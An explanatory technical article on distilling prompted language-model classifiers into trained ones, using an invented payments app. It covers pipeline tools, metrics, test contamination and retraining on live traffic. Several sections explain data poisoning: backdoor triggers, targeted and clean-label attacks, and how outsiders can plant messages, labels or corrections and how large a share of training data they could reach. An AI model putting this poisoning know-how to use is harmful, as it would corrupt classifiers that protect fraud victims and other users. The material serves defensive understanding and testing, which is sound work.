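# Turning prompted language models into trained classifiers: data poisoning, data leakage and testing

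## Prompted classifiers, trained classifiers and data poisoning

Text classification means giving each piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, the topic of a news story, or the department that should answer a letter. A team that wanted a classifier once had to collect texts, pay people to label them and train a model on the result. Large language models, which are general-purpose systems that generate text, let a team skip that work at the start. The team describes the labels in a written instruction, called a prompt, and sends it to the model with each text. Many teams later use the stored answers to train a smaller, cheaper model for the same job. These answers replace human labels, so anyone who can influence the stored data can influence the new model. Deliberately interfering with the model in this way is called data poisoning.

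The example from here on is an invented company that runs a payments app. It sorts customers' messages into "fraud report" and "other" so that staff see the fraud reports first. The company logs 20,000 messages a month with the labels they received, and randomly samples 5,000 of them to train its own model.

### One message, two classifiers

Suppose a customer writes, "Someone rang, said they were my bank, and now £240 is missing." The app starts out with a *prompted classifier*, a general language model that chooses one label based on its prompt, with no training on the task. The app's prompt defines a fraud report, tells the model to give only the label and ends with the customer's message. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes "fraud report". The app stores the message and the answer in its *request log*.

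OpenAI's *Multiclass Classification for Transactions*, a worked example for developers, includes a real prompt of this sort. The prompt describes the task of sorting the National Library of Scotland's payments of more than £25,000, lists five categories and allows "Could not classify" as an answer. GPT-4 classified a builder's invoice as "Building Improvement" without being given any labelled examples.

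A *trained classifier* does not need such instructions, because developers have already adjusted its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, using labelled examples of this one task. They usually start from a *base model* that somebody else pretrained on general text and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on the smaller, task-specific set. A common base is BERT, a compact model that reads a whole text at once and does not generate text. For the message about the £240, the fine-tuned model might produce a score of 2.9 for "fraud report" and −0.4 for "other". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, here about 0.96 and 0.04, and the app chooses the label with the higher probability.

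### Why teams switch

The usual reasons for replacing a prompted classifier with a trained one are cost, delay and consistency, and their importance varies from user to user. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three fine-tuned models of the BERT family with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (neither still current) on four public datasets. For sorting news stories by topic, a million requests cost between $5.73 and $10.44 with the trained models and between $276 and $1,272 with the prompted ones, at January 2026 prices. At those rates, the payments app's 20,000 messages a month would cost roughly $6 to $25 with the prompted models, too little to justify building a training pipeline. A service with a million messages a day would pay roughly $8,000 to $38,000 a month, which is enough to justify one.

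The trained models also tended to respond faster. On the news stories, their median response times were 108 to 197 milliseconds, against 332 to 1,435 for the prompted models, whose slowest one per cent of answers could take more than five seconds. On long film reviews, though, GPT-4o was faster, with a median of 345 milliseconds against 480 for BERT and 622 for RoBERTa, because the trained models ran on small servers without graphics processors.

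For a small application, consistency may be the better reason. A provider can change a hosted model without notice, but a team can save numbered versions of its own classifier and go back to them. Hosted models also vary between runs. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out that even a temperature of 0, the least random setting, does not guarantee identical answers, and that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature at all. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation hardly matters for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matters a good deal for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Clear-cut messages should therefore get the same label every time, while borderline ones may not. The effect on overall scores is small. In Valdes Gonzalez's experiments, the prompted models' scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.25 points out of 100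 over three runs.

Accuracy alone does not decide the choice, because neither approach scored higher on every dataset in those experiments. The scores are macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every class equal weight. On the news stories, the best trained model scored 94.6 and prompting scored 91.4. The two approaches tied on short film-review phrases, and on full reviews prompting scored 96.5 and the best trained model 94.8. The trained models had learned from between 25,000 and 560,000 examples with the datasets' own labels. The payments app has only 5,000 examples, labelled by a language model, so it may not get the same results.

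Some teams keep the prompted model alongside the trained classifier. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned model sorted survey responses and sent any it classified with confidence below 0.5 to GPT-3.5, a much older model. Together they reached an F1 of 97.5% at 4.4% of the inference cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. The payments app would need a higher threshold because it has only two labels, so the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5.

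### What training optimises

Fine-tuning a classifier means searching for weights $\theta$ that make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a text, $y_i$ is the label beside it in the training file, and $N$ is the number of examples, 5,000 for the app. The model assigns some probability to the listed label. The negative logarithm of that probability is near zero when the probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss is the average of these values over the training set. Training software works through the examples in small batches and shifts the weights a little each time in the direction that lowers the loss. (Where the trained model is itself a generative language model, the probability of a label is the product of the probabilities of its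 tokens.)

The model gives the message about the missing £240 a probability of 0.96 for "fraud report". If the file lists it as a fraud report, it contributes about 0.04 to the sum. If the file lists it as "other", it contributes about 3.3, and the weights shift towards "other" for similar texts. Because $y_i$ is the label in the file, whether or not it is correct, a wrong label affects training whether it was added maliciously or by accident.

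### The teacher's answers as labels

In distillation, one model (the *teacher*) labels data and another (the *student*) trains on those labels. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a typical case. The large model DeepSeek-V3 labeled each Polish text three times for 24 emotional qualities, human annotators checked the combined labels, and four smaller models trained on the result.

A student can learn from more than the teacher's chosen label. *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (2026) writes the loss as a weighted sum:

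$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(z_S, y_{\text{gold}}) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(z_S, y_{\text{teacher}}) + \beta T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_S/T),\, p^{(T)}_{\text{teacher}}\big)$$

CE (cross-entropy) is the same negative log-probability as before, computed from the student's scores $z_S$, once for a trusted label and once for the teacher's top label. The KL term measures how far the student's full set of probabilities is from the teacher's after both are flattened. Dividing the student's scores by a temperature $T$ flattens them, and a matching adjustment flattens the teacher's probabilities. The weights $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ set how much each term counts. The payments app has no trusted labels for its 5,000 messages, and its log contains the teacher's answers without their probabilities, so only the middle term is left. That term is the plain loss above with the teacher's answer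 in place of $y_i$.

The student is trained to reproduce the teacher's mistakes along with its correct labels. If the prompted classifier labels messages about fake landlords "other", the student lowers its loss by doing the same. *CHSM8* (2026), a project on chess playing styles, reports that by its own check 4.7% of the teacher's labels were wrong, as were 4.5% of the labels from a student trained on three million of the teacher's label sets. A student's errors can also differ from its teacher's. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used labels from Llama Guard 3, an open safety model with 8 billion parameters, to train small models to recognise harmful prompts. Their smallest generative student raised false alarms on 3.8% of harmless prompts, compared with the teacher's 4.8%, though the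 teacher did better on other material.

Human review can catch some of the errors, but only in the examples people check. OpenAI ran its prompt on 101 transactions, hand-corrected the 15 labelled "Could not classify", and fine-tuned a model on the whole set. Any transaction the prompt had put in the wrong category would have stayed mislabelled in the training data.

### Three aims of poisoning

In its standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. A *poisoned example* is one that somebody has planted or altered to change the trained model's behaviour. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning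 from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model.

*General damage*, also called an availability attack, lowers the classifier's overall performance until the classifier is unusable. NIST describes an early case in which researchers filled spam emails with words that appear in legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on those emails began to block legitimate messages.

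Targeted poisoning causes *errors on chosen inputs* without affecting the classifier's performance on others. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) distinguishes attacks by two sets of inputs, one on which the attacker wants the classifier to fail and one on which its performance must hold. In a targeted attack, the first set may be a single text or a whole group, such as every message to the payments app about one shop.

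A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*, which can be a word, a phrase or a style of writing. *SAGE* (2026) says the attacker controls "a whole region of input space rather than a single point". The classifier would put any fraud report containing the trigger in "other".

NIST describes backdoors as attacks that need control of both the training data and the later inputs. In the payments app, victims write the fraud reports, so a trigger that the fraudster has to insert is of little use for hiding them. Fendley and colleagues allow for attacks in which nobody alters the later input. The name of a fake shop would work like that, because its victims type it without being asked. In practice, there is little difference here between a backdoor and a targeted attack on a group.

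None of this is easy to carry out, as NIST says. The cases it documents include attackers who sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and others who submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Both services kept updating their classifiers on whatever they received, as the payments app would if it retrained from its log.

### Two measures, and what the usual one misses

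*Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test inputs that the classifier $f$ labels correctly. For a test set $D$ of texts $x$ with true labels $y$:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ stands for 1 when the statement in brackets holds and for 0 otherwise. *Attack success rate* is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that receive the label $t$ the attacker wants:

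$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}\mathbf{1}[f(\tau(x))=t]$$

Here $A$ is the set of chosen inputs and $\tau$ adds the trigger. For a targeted attack without a trigger, $\tau$ leaves the text unchanged. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) adds the trigger only to test items whose true class is not the target. If $A$ also included items from the target class, here "other", every "other" message that the classifier labels correctly would count as a success for the attacker.

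Suppose the payments app tests two classifiers on 1,000 messages, 50 of them fraud reports. The figures are as invented as the app.

| | Honest classifier | Backdoored classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" messages labelled correctly (of 950) | 930 | 930 |
| Fraud reports labelled correctly (of 50) | 45 | 44 |
| Clean accuracy | 97.5% | 97.4% |
| Fraud reports labelled "other" once they contain the trigger (of 50) | 5 | 48 |
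| Attack success rate | 10% | 96% |

The backdoored model has high clean accuracy because the ordinary test messages do not contain the trigger that sets off the planted behaviour. Minimising the training loss does not push the model to do worse on these messages either, since most of the training set is still honest. A targeted attack on one text is as hard to see, because one error in 1,000 changes the score by only a tenth of a percentage point. NIST notes that standard performance measures usually reveal general damage, though in this example a classifier that labelled everything "other" would still have a clean accuracy of 95%. The 10% attack success rate in the honest column comes from ordinary mistakes, so only the excess over 10% is due to the attack.

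*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that an average success rate can also mislead, because it hides how much harder some chosen inputs are to attack than others.

Both measures require true labels. A *gold set* consists of test examples that trusted people have labelled independently of the teacher and that are never used in training. If the app instead tests the classifier on messages from its own log and treats the teacher's answers as correct, it measures how often the classifier agrees with the teacher. Those test messages may also include poisoned ones with false labels, and a classifier that has learned to reproduce the false labels is then marked correct.

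### Two meanings of "leakage"

Security researchers and people who build test sets use the word "leakage" to mean different things. *Training-data disclosure* is the escape of information about training examples through the log store, the model or its answers. NIST classifies attacks of this kind as privacy compromises. They include reconstruction, which recovers the content of training examples, and membership inference, which determines whether a given record was in the training set. In the payments app, disclosure harms the customer whose message gets out.

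*Test contamination* is overlap between training and test data. It makes the test score too high, which misleads the team about how well its classifier works. Cruz Filho and colleagues guarded against it by normalising the text of every prompt, computing a fingerprint of the result, and deleting from the training data any prompt whose fingerprint also appeared in the test data. An optional second pass looked for near-duplicates.

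OpenAI's transactions show how easily the problem can arise. The same suppliers bill the library repeatedly, and a random split of the 101 rows left 31 distinct examples for training and 8 for validation. The fine-tuned model classified 20 of the 21 validation rows correctly. The example includes no check for rows that appear on both sides of the split, and GPT-4 produced most of the labels.

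## How tools turn logged requests into a trained classifier

The payments app starts with a log of customers' messages and the labels its prompted classifier gave them. Several companies sell services that turn such a log into a smaller model, and free software can do much of the same work. Most of these tools follow roughly the same stages, which the table shows for the payments app.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
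|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Each request and the model's answer | 20,000 log records a month | The developer who turns logging on |
| Filter | The log | 5,000 records for training | The developer who sets the filter |
| Relabel | Messages with their old labels | The same messages with new labels | Whoever picks the new teacher or corrects labels by hand |
| Remove fixed text | Records that each contain the whole prompt | Messages and labels only | The developer |
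| Split | 5,000 labelled messages | A training set and a validation set | The developer or the service |
| Train | The training set and a base model | A trained classifier | The developer, who picks the base model and settings |
| Compare | The old and new classifiers and a test set | Scores for both | The team, which sets the pass mark |
| Switch traffic | The chosen classifier | Labels for live messages | The team or the service |
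| Retrain | New log records and corrections | A new version of the classifier | The team, a schedule or an automated agent |

### From the log to a training file

A developer can usually set up logging in a few minutes. OpenPipe, a service for replacing prompts with fine-tuned models, supplies a software library that stores every request and response. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using many companies' models, the developer turns on "invocation logging" and chooses where to store the records. OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) introduced a simpler method, in which the developer adds a `store` flag to a request and OpenAI keeps the input and output. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI stored completions & distillation (preview)* describes the same flag for customers who use OpenAI's models on Azure.

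A log record contains more than a text and a label. The sample record in AWS's *Option 2* (2026), a guide to training from Bedrock's logs, includes the time, the caller's identity, the model's name, the full prompt, the full answer and the developer's tags, such as "project: CustomerService". The answer, a story about two dogs, stops mid-sentence at its 300-token limit. A student trained on many such records would learn to stop mid-sentence. A classifier's answers are too short to be cut off this way, but its log can contain other unusable answers, such as a sentence of explanation where the app expected "fraud report" or "other".

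The student learns only from the records that pass a filter. Bedrock filters records by tags that the developer attaches when sending the request. Because the model has not yet answered, a tag can show that a request came from the fraud desk but not that the answer was wrong. OpenPipe lets developers change the tags on stored records later and leave out requests with bad outputs, so a correction by the payments app's staff could still affect which records are used.

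Bedrock's filters also allow only one kind of logical operator at a time, so a developer can require several tags with AND or exclude some with NOT, but not both. To keep messages from the fraud desk but leave out staff tests, the payments app would need to tag every real message "sender: customer" and then require both that tag and the fraud desk's.

For training, AWS recommends at least 100 pairs of prompts and responses and accepts no more than 15,000, a number the payments app would log in about three weeks. Microsoft requires only 10 stored completions but recommends hundreds or thousands. Once the developer selects completions and presses "Distill", Azure creates a training file that nobody can open or download, so the developer has to inspect the examples before then.

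Relabelling replaces the logged answers with better ones. OpenPipe offers it as a separate step, in which a more powerful model answers the stored requests again. Bedrock makes it part of the training job. According to AWS's *Customize a model with distillation in Amazon Bedrock*, the developer can have the service read only the prompts in the log, and the teacher then answers them again. Bedrock may also generate similar prompts for the teacher to answer, so the payments app might be trained partly on fraud reports that no customer wrote. This "data synthesis" can enlarge the set to as many as 15,000 pairs, and the developer pays for the extra calls to the teacher.

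The other option in Bedrock is to use the logged responses as they are. This is faster and cheaper, but it rules out data synthesis. The teacher named in the job must also be the model that produced the responses, or Bedrock ignores the logs. If the payments app had changed its prompted model halfway through the year, Bedrock could use only the records from one of the two models.

The next stage removes the text that every request shares. Suppose the payments app's instructions take up 400 tokens and a typical message takes up 30. A trained classifier doesn't need the instructions, so OpenPipe's *pruning rules* remove unchanging text like this from the training data and from later requests, which would cut a typical request from 430 tokens to 30. The drawback is that the company can no longer change the classifier's behaviour by editing the prompt. If it decided that messages about fake landlords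 should count as fraud reports, it would have to relabel examples and retrain.

Developers must also treat the fixed text the same way in training and in live use. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on an automated retraining system, describes a run in which accuracy dropped to 11% because the evaluation left out the system prompt that the model required. A developer who prunes the fixed text in the training data but not in live requests risks a similar failure.

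Finally, the developer or the service splits the data into a training set and a *validation set*, labelled examples held back to check the model during development. Bedrock splits the data after adding any synthetic pairs, so two versions of the same message could end up in different sets, which is a form of test contamination. OpenAI advised developers to create the evaluation before collecting the training data.

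### Training, comparing and switching over

Developers train a classifier mostly by filling in a form. In OpenPipe's *Fine Tuning via Webapp*, the developer opens a dataset, selects a base model, adjusts the settings or pruning rules if necessary, and presses "Start Training". The job takes between a few minutes and several hours. In AWS's *Submit a model distillation job in Amazon Bedrock* (2026), the developer specifies the teacher and student models, the location of the logs, the filters and an access role (the set of permissions that lets Bedrock read the storage that holds the logs). Anyone who can write to that storage could alter the training data.

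These services mostly train smaller generative models, which write the label out as text. This makes the old model easy to replace, because the app can read the new model's answers in the same way. Like the old model, the new one can give an answer that isn't on the list of labels. A BERT-style classifier avoids this problem because it only produces scores for the labels it was trained on.

OpenPipe lets developers evaluate the old and new models by comparing their answers side by side, having a language model judge each answer against a written criterion, or writing their own code to check the outputs. For the payments app, a few lines of code that compare each label with a gold set would be enough. Azure can turn stored completions into an evaluation dataset, but those answers come from the teacher, so the dataset cannot replace a gold set.

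OpenPipe starts hosting the new model when training ends, and the developer can switch traffic to it by changing the model name in the app's code. The service also has a fallback option for when the new model fails or takes too long to answer, but this does not help if the classifier promptly returns the wrong label. To deal with wrong labels, the team has to check the new model's answers and keep the old model available.

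### A complete run in DSPy

DSPy's *Tutorial* on classification fine-tuning shows most of these stages in one short program. DSPy is a Python library for building software from language-model calls. The tutorial uses Banking77, a public dataset of bank customers' queries, each with one of 77 labels such as `card_arrival` or `exchange_rate`. The task resembles the payments app's but has far more categories.

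The tutorial begins with 500 queries and hides their labels. The teacher is GPT-4o-mini, and the student is Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters that runs on the developer's own GPU. The program sends each query to the teacher, which writes out its reasoning and then chooses a label. DSPy records the query, reasoning and label, then fine-tunes the student on all 500 records, so every label the student trains on comes from the teacher.

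The resulting student labelled 51 of 99 test queries correctly, and the teacher labelled 55 of 100 correctly on the same set. The difference is too small to mean much on a test of this size, but it suggests the student learned to do the task about as well as its teacher.

The second run uses the hidden labels to check the teacher's work. For each query, DSPy compares the teacher's label with the one in the dataset. If they match, the record goes into the training set, and if they differ, DSPy throws the record away. In symbols, the training set becomes:

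$$D_{\text{kept}} = \{(x_i, r_i, \hat{y}_i) : \hat{y}_i = y_i\}$$

Here $x_i$ is the query, $r_i$ is the teacher's reasoning, $\hat{y}_i$ is the teacher's label and $y_i$ is the known label. If the teacher was right as often on these queries as on the test set, about 275 of the 500 records would have remained. The student trained on the filtered records scored 85 out of 98. (One test query in the first run and two in the second produced no score. Counting them as errors gives 51% and 85%.)

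A student can beat its teacher by 30 points on this dataset because many of the teacher's errors come from having no examples of how the dataset uses its labels. For "why hasnt my card come in yet?", the teacher, GPT-4o-mini, chose `card_delivery_estimate`, which is a reasonable answer, but the dataset's label is `card_arrival`. The teacher received only the names of the 77 labels, while the student trained on filtered records that showed how the dataset's labellers applied them.

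The filter needs a known label for every query, so the second run did not save any labelling. A team with 500 correct labels could also train on them directly and keep all 500 examples, but the tutorial does not include that comparison. The filter adds reasoning texts that lead to correct labels, though according to DSPy this kind of task may not gain much from explicit reasoning.

Discarding the teacher's mistakes also removes the examples that would be most useful for training the student. If the payments app's teacher always labelled messages about fake landlords "other", a filter based on correct labels would delete all of them, leaving no fraud reports of that kind in the student's training data. Since the correct labels are already available, fixing those records would be better than dropping them.

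The finished student still receives the full prompt, which lists all 77 labels three times, and writes out its reasoning before the label, so each request is long even though the model is small. Pruning the prompt and training the student to give only the label would make it cheaper to run, but the tutorial does not test how that would affect accuracy. The tutorial's test set has other weaknesses, which matter more when a team uses such a score to approve a release.

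### Training data without a log

A team that has no log yet, or does not want to train on its customers' messages, can find or generate examples instead. *Prompt2Model* (Viswanathan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) starts from a written prompt and a few examples. It searches Hugging Face, a public library of models and datasets, for datasets that fit the task and shows the user the 25 closest matches. The user can reject them all or pick one and say which columns contain the input and the output.

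The system then prompts GPT-3.5 to generate more examples. At first, 120 of 200 generated question-answering examples were duplicates. Adding a random sample of earlier examples to each request cut that number to 25. When GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the same input, the system kept the most frequent one, or the shortest of those tied for most frequent. Unlike DSPy's filter, this one needs no known labels, but it cannot remove a mistake that GPT-3.5 makes every time.

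The system also chooses the student model automatically. It compares a description of the task with the descriptions of models on Hugging Face, favours models with many downloads and leaves out any larger than 3 GB. It then adds the user's instructions to every training example, instead of pruning them, and fine-tunes the student for about an hour.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks, none of them text classification. On questions about a passage of text, the student gave exactly the right answer 61.5% of the time, against 42.1% for GPT-3.5. It also did better at converting expressions of time to a standard form. It did much worse at turning Japanese requests into Python code, scoring 13.1 against 37.3. The generated data for that task lacked variety, and 45 of its 5,000 examples were different ways of asking for the largest number in a list.

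Their cost comparison is more useful for a team choosing between the two approaches. On the questions about a passage, a model trained on 3,000 examples that people had written for that task scored 61.6, and those examples would have cost about $540. A model trained on 3,000 examples from a related dataset and 3,000 generated ones scored 61.5, and that data cost about $5. Training on the generated examples alone gave a score of only 44.2, barely above GPT-3.5 itself. Most of the gain came from data that people had written for a similar purpose, so the method depends on such data existing. The payments app could use Banking77, but a company with an unusual task might find nothing suitable.

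Atreja and colleagues describe a similar mode that starts from a task description alone, and they did test it on classification. Their system trained GLiNER2, a compact model for labelling text, to recognise spam messages. The model's F1 score rose from 0.159 without training to 0.997 after ten rounds. They used the same validation set to guide the changes in each round and to calculate the final score, so the model would probably score somewhat lower on new messages.

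### Which services are still available

OpenAI was the first company named here to start closing its pipeline. In October 2024 it combined stored completions, evaluation and fine-tuning in a single workflow. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Since 2 July it has refused new jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, no organisation will be able to start new jobs.

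OpenAI's evaluation platform, Evals, is closing sooner. OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that existing evaluations would become read-only on 31 October and that the platform would shut down on 30 November. The company directs users to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

Fine-tuned models will keep working only until OpenAI retires their base models. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A company with a classifier based on GPT-4o mini will be unable to retrain it from 6 January and will lose the classifier itself on 14 January. DSPy's tutorial will also need a different teacher model after that.

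These closures limit one advantage of a trained classifier, the ability to return to an earlier version. A team can do this only if it has the weights or the provider still runs them. Open models such as Llama-3.2-1B avoid this problem because the team can store the weights itself. It is also worth keeping the request log in an exportable form, so that the team can use the same examples to train a new student on another service. OpenPipe allows such exports, but Azure does not let customers download the training files it builds from stored completions.

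OpenAI's timetable applies to OpenAI's own platform, and Microsoft still described its Azure version as a preview in November 2025. AWS still documents distillation from logs in Bedrock. The cloud-computing company CoreWeave announced in September 2025 that it was buying OpenPipe, and OpenPipe's documentation still covered the fine-tuning service in July 2026.

Snowflake, which hosts companies' business data, has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. *Snowflake Cortex Training* (Winks) reports that the company announced Cortex Training on 2 June 2026 and released it as a public preview. The service trains open models from the Qwen and Mistral families on a company's own data without moving the data out of Snowflake. Snowflake claims that the service could deliver up to twice as many training runs for the same spending on processors (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

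Snowflake already had a simpler service, Cortex Fine-tuning, which takes any table with a column of prompts and a column of completions. In a Snowflake guide to training a classifier this way, a large model sorts customers' support tickets into categories, and a smaller model then trains on the results. The training data is an ordinary business table, so any employee or program with permission to edit it can affect the model.

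### Retraining on live traffic

A classifier trained once can become outdated as customers' messages change. When a new scam appears, the payments app's model hasn't been trained on any examples of it. Pioneer, a service from Fastino Labs, tries to solve this by retraining deployed models on their own live traffic.

Pioneer's *Adaptive Inference* describes the process. The customer's app sends its requests through Pioneer, which logs them and selects those that seem ambiguous or that the model labelled with low confidence. The customer can mark any answer as incorrect and send the right one. Pioneer uses the selected requests and the corrections to generate more training data, then fine-tunes a new version of the model and tests it on held-out examples.

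In June 2026, Fastino promised that Pioneer would put any better version into service automatically, so that the model would improve "without any action from you". By late July, Fastino was instructing customers to review the results and deploy a version themselves, though the summary at the top of the instructions page still advertised automatic promotion. In both accounts, the app keeps using the same model name when the model behind it changes, so a team that relies on the name to know which version it is running would have to keep its own record of each change.

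On its website, Pioneer advertises updates "only when your model is better". Whether a model is better depends on the test, and Atreja and colleagues at Fastino explain in a technical report how their system decides. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs the process, starting with a log in which every answer has a pass or fail verdict, a corrected answer and a reason. The verdicts can come from a person, another language model or a fixed scoring rule, and a person's verdict overrides the others.

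The agent groups the failures by cause and sets aside those that training cannot fix, such as ambiguous messages or errors in the prompt. It then writes new inputs to confirm that the deployed model has each weakness. If the payments app's model kept missing fraud reports about fake shops, the agent would write several more such reports and check whether the model missed those too.

Corrected failures normally make up 40 to 60% of the training set. Another 25 to 35% is *hard negatives*, texts that resemble one category but belong to another, such as "My bank rang to say my new card is on its way". The remaining 10 to 20% comes from the previous training set and helps preserve what the last version learned. Each time, the agent trains from the original base model rather than the last version, so that restoring an old dataset also restores the old behaviour. A bad example therefore affects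 the model only while it is in the training set, though the agent may carry it over from the previous set.

Another rule prevents any label from having more than three times as many examples as another. At the 5% rate of fraud reports assumed earlier, the payments app's 5,000 messages would include about 250 of them, so the agent could use at most 750 of the others. Fraud reports would make up 25% of that mixture, five times their share in practice. A model trained on it would probably catch more fraud reports but also raise more false alarms.

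For deployed models, the agent looks for the training set-up $\pi$ (the data, the settings and the form of the answers) that solves this problem:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} f(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(\pi; \mathcal{R}) \le 2$$

The function $f$ is the new model's score on the evaluation set, and $r$ is the number of examples in a set $\mathcal{R}$ that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A new version normally needs a score of at least 0.96 on the past failures and no more than two new errors on $\mathcal{R}$. It must also pass the previous round's evaluation set. If it fails, the agent tries again or returns to the best earlier version. The agent may lower the 0.96 threshold if it concludes that training cannot fix the remaining failures.

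The report's main classification test uses queries from CLINC150, a public dataset of requests to a digital assistant. GLiNER2 sorted 2,999 of them into 30 categories and got 453 wrong, an accuracy of 84.9%. The agent found, for example, that the model had labelled 39 of 40 failed queries about flight status, and 23 of 26 about the wait for a replacement card, as questions about the time. It traced both errors to the opening words "how long". The agent then built a training set of 1,254 examples, and the new model correctly classified 450 of the 453 failed queries and 197 of 198 previously correct ones. The run took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48.

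Atreja and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the two figures cover different sets of queries. The old model got 84.9% of all 2,999 queries right, and the new model fixed 99.3% of the old model's 453 failures. The corrected failures were also a source of training data, so the 99.3% partly measures memorisation and does not show how well the model would handle new queries. The result of 197 out of 198 is better evidence that retraining did little damage, though it covers fewer than a tenth of the queries that the old model had answered correctly.

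One of the three remaining errors in this test was a mistake in the dataset, which had labelled a question about the weather as a question about a replacement card. The agent added 17 examples to fix the other two, but the score fell to 98.5%, so the agent went back to the first version, as intended.

The verdicts came from the correct labels included with CLINC150. The payments app has no such labels for its live messages, so its verdicts would have to come from staff or from a language model acting as a judge. A judge model that makes the same mistakes as the teacher would mark them as correct. Pioneer also applies a person's correction to similar messages, which saves work but can spread a mistaken or dishonest correction.

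In the same report, Atreja and colleagues test what happens when a company retrains on unfiltered logs. They built artificial logs for seven tasks and made them progressively worse over three stages. In the last stage, 40% of the examples were what they call poisonous: questions with false premises, swapped labels, attempts to manipulate the model or plain nonsense. Their definition is broader than the one used here, because it includes bad data that nobody planted. Their "naive" baseline trained on everything, including many of the model's own uncorrected mistakes, and always deployed the newest version.

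On school maths problems, accuracy under the naive approach fell from 71.6% to 62.6% after the first bad stage and ended at 64.7%. With the Pioneer agent, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.2%. Part of the final gap of 16.5 points comes from the baseline's policy of always deploying the newest model. A team that kept its first model would have stayed at 71.6%, 6.9 points above the naive result. The agent kept the old version whenever a new one scored worse, so it could never finish below its own starting point.

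In a more controlled experiment on the same task, every training example had a correct answer, so only the choice of examples differed. When 40% of the examples were poisonous, training on all of them gave 64.4% accuracy, training on only the clean ones gave 71.2%, and training on the agent's selection gave 72.2%. The last two results differ by about six answers on the 572 test questions, so most of the benefit came from leaving out bad examples rather than from the agent's more elaborate choices. Neither the maths problems nor the other six tasks involved sorting customers' messages, so the size of the benefit for the payments app is uncertain.

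## How outsiders can put examples and labels into the training set

The payments app trains its classifier on messages from the public, so anyone who can write to the company can add to the training data. How much harm someone can do depends on which parts of an example they control. Each example has a text and a label, and a rule or a person selects it from a larger log. A customer who sends a message controls the text, while a hired annotator controls the label. An employee who edits the tags on log records may control neither the text nor the label but still decide which records the student trains on.

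| Route | Text | Label | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of the app | Yes | No | Only by sending more messages |
| Text that misleads the teacher | Yes | Indirectly, if the text fools the teacher | Only by sending more messages |
| Ratings | Yes, in the attacker's own messages | Can only approve or reject the model's answer | Yes, if the team trains on approved answers |
| Corrections | Yes, in the attacker's own messages | Yes | Yes, if the team favours corrected records |
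| Tags used as filters | No | No | Yes |
| Hired annotators | No | Yes | Only by skipping texts |
| Outside datasets | Yes | Yes | No, the team has to choose the dataset |
| Write access to the log store | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Ordinary use of the app

Suppose the people behind a fake shop open customer accounts and send 400 of the month's 20,000 messages. The company then samples 5,000 messages at random for training. If the log contains $N$ messages and $K$ of them are planted, a random sample of $n$ messages will on average include this many planted ones:

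$$n\,\frac{K}{N} = 5{,}000 \times \frac{400}{20{,}000} = 100$$

The expected 100 planted messages make up 2% of the training set. This number varies little by chance. Its standard deviation is about 8.6, so roughly 95% of samples would contain between 83 and 117 planted messages. Random sampling leaves out three-quarters of both the planted and the honest messages, so the attackers have the same share of the training set as of the log.

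Attackers who write 2% of all the messages can write a much larger share of those with the rarer label. At the 5% rate assumed earlier, the 4,900 honest messages in the sample include 245 fraud reports. If attackers trying to overwhelm staff with false alarms got their 100 messages labeled "fraud report", they would have written 29% of the examples with that label. The Pioneer agent's three-to-one limit between labels would then cut the "other" messages to 1,035, raising the planted share of the whole set from 2% to about 7%. If the planted messages were labeled "other" instead, the same limit would discard most of them and leave about 15.

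A planted message can do harm even when its label is correct. Fendley and colleagues call an attack *clean-label* if a human labeller would agree with the label on every example the attacker has modified. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied an early example in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. They assumed that an organisation retrained the filter periodically, for example every week, on all the email its members received. The attacker could write anything in the body of an email but could not choose the headers. The attack emails were spam, and SpamBayes always trained on them as spam.

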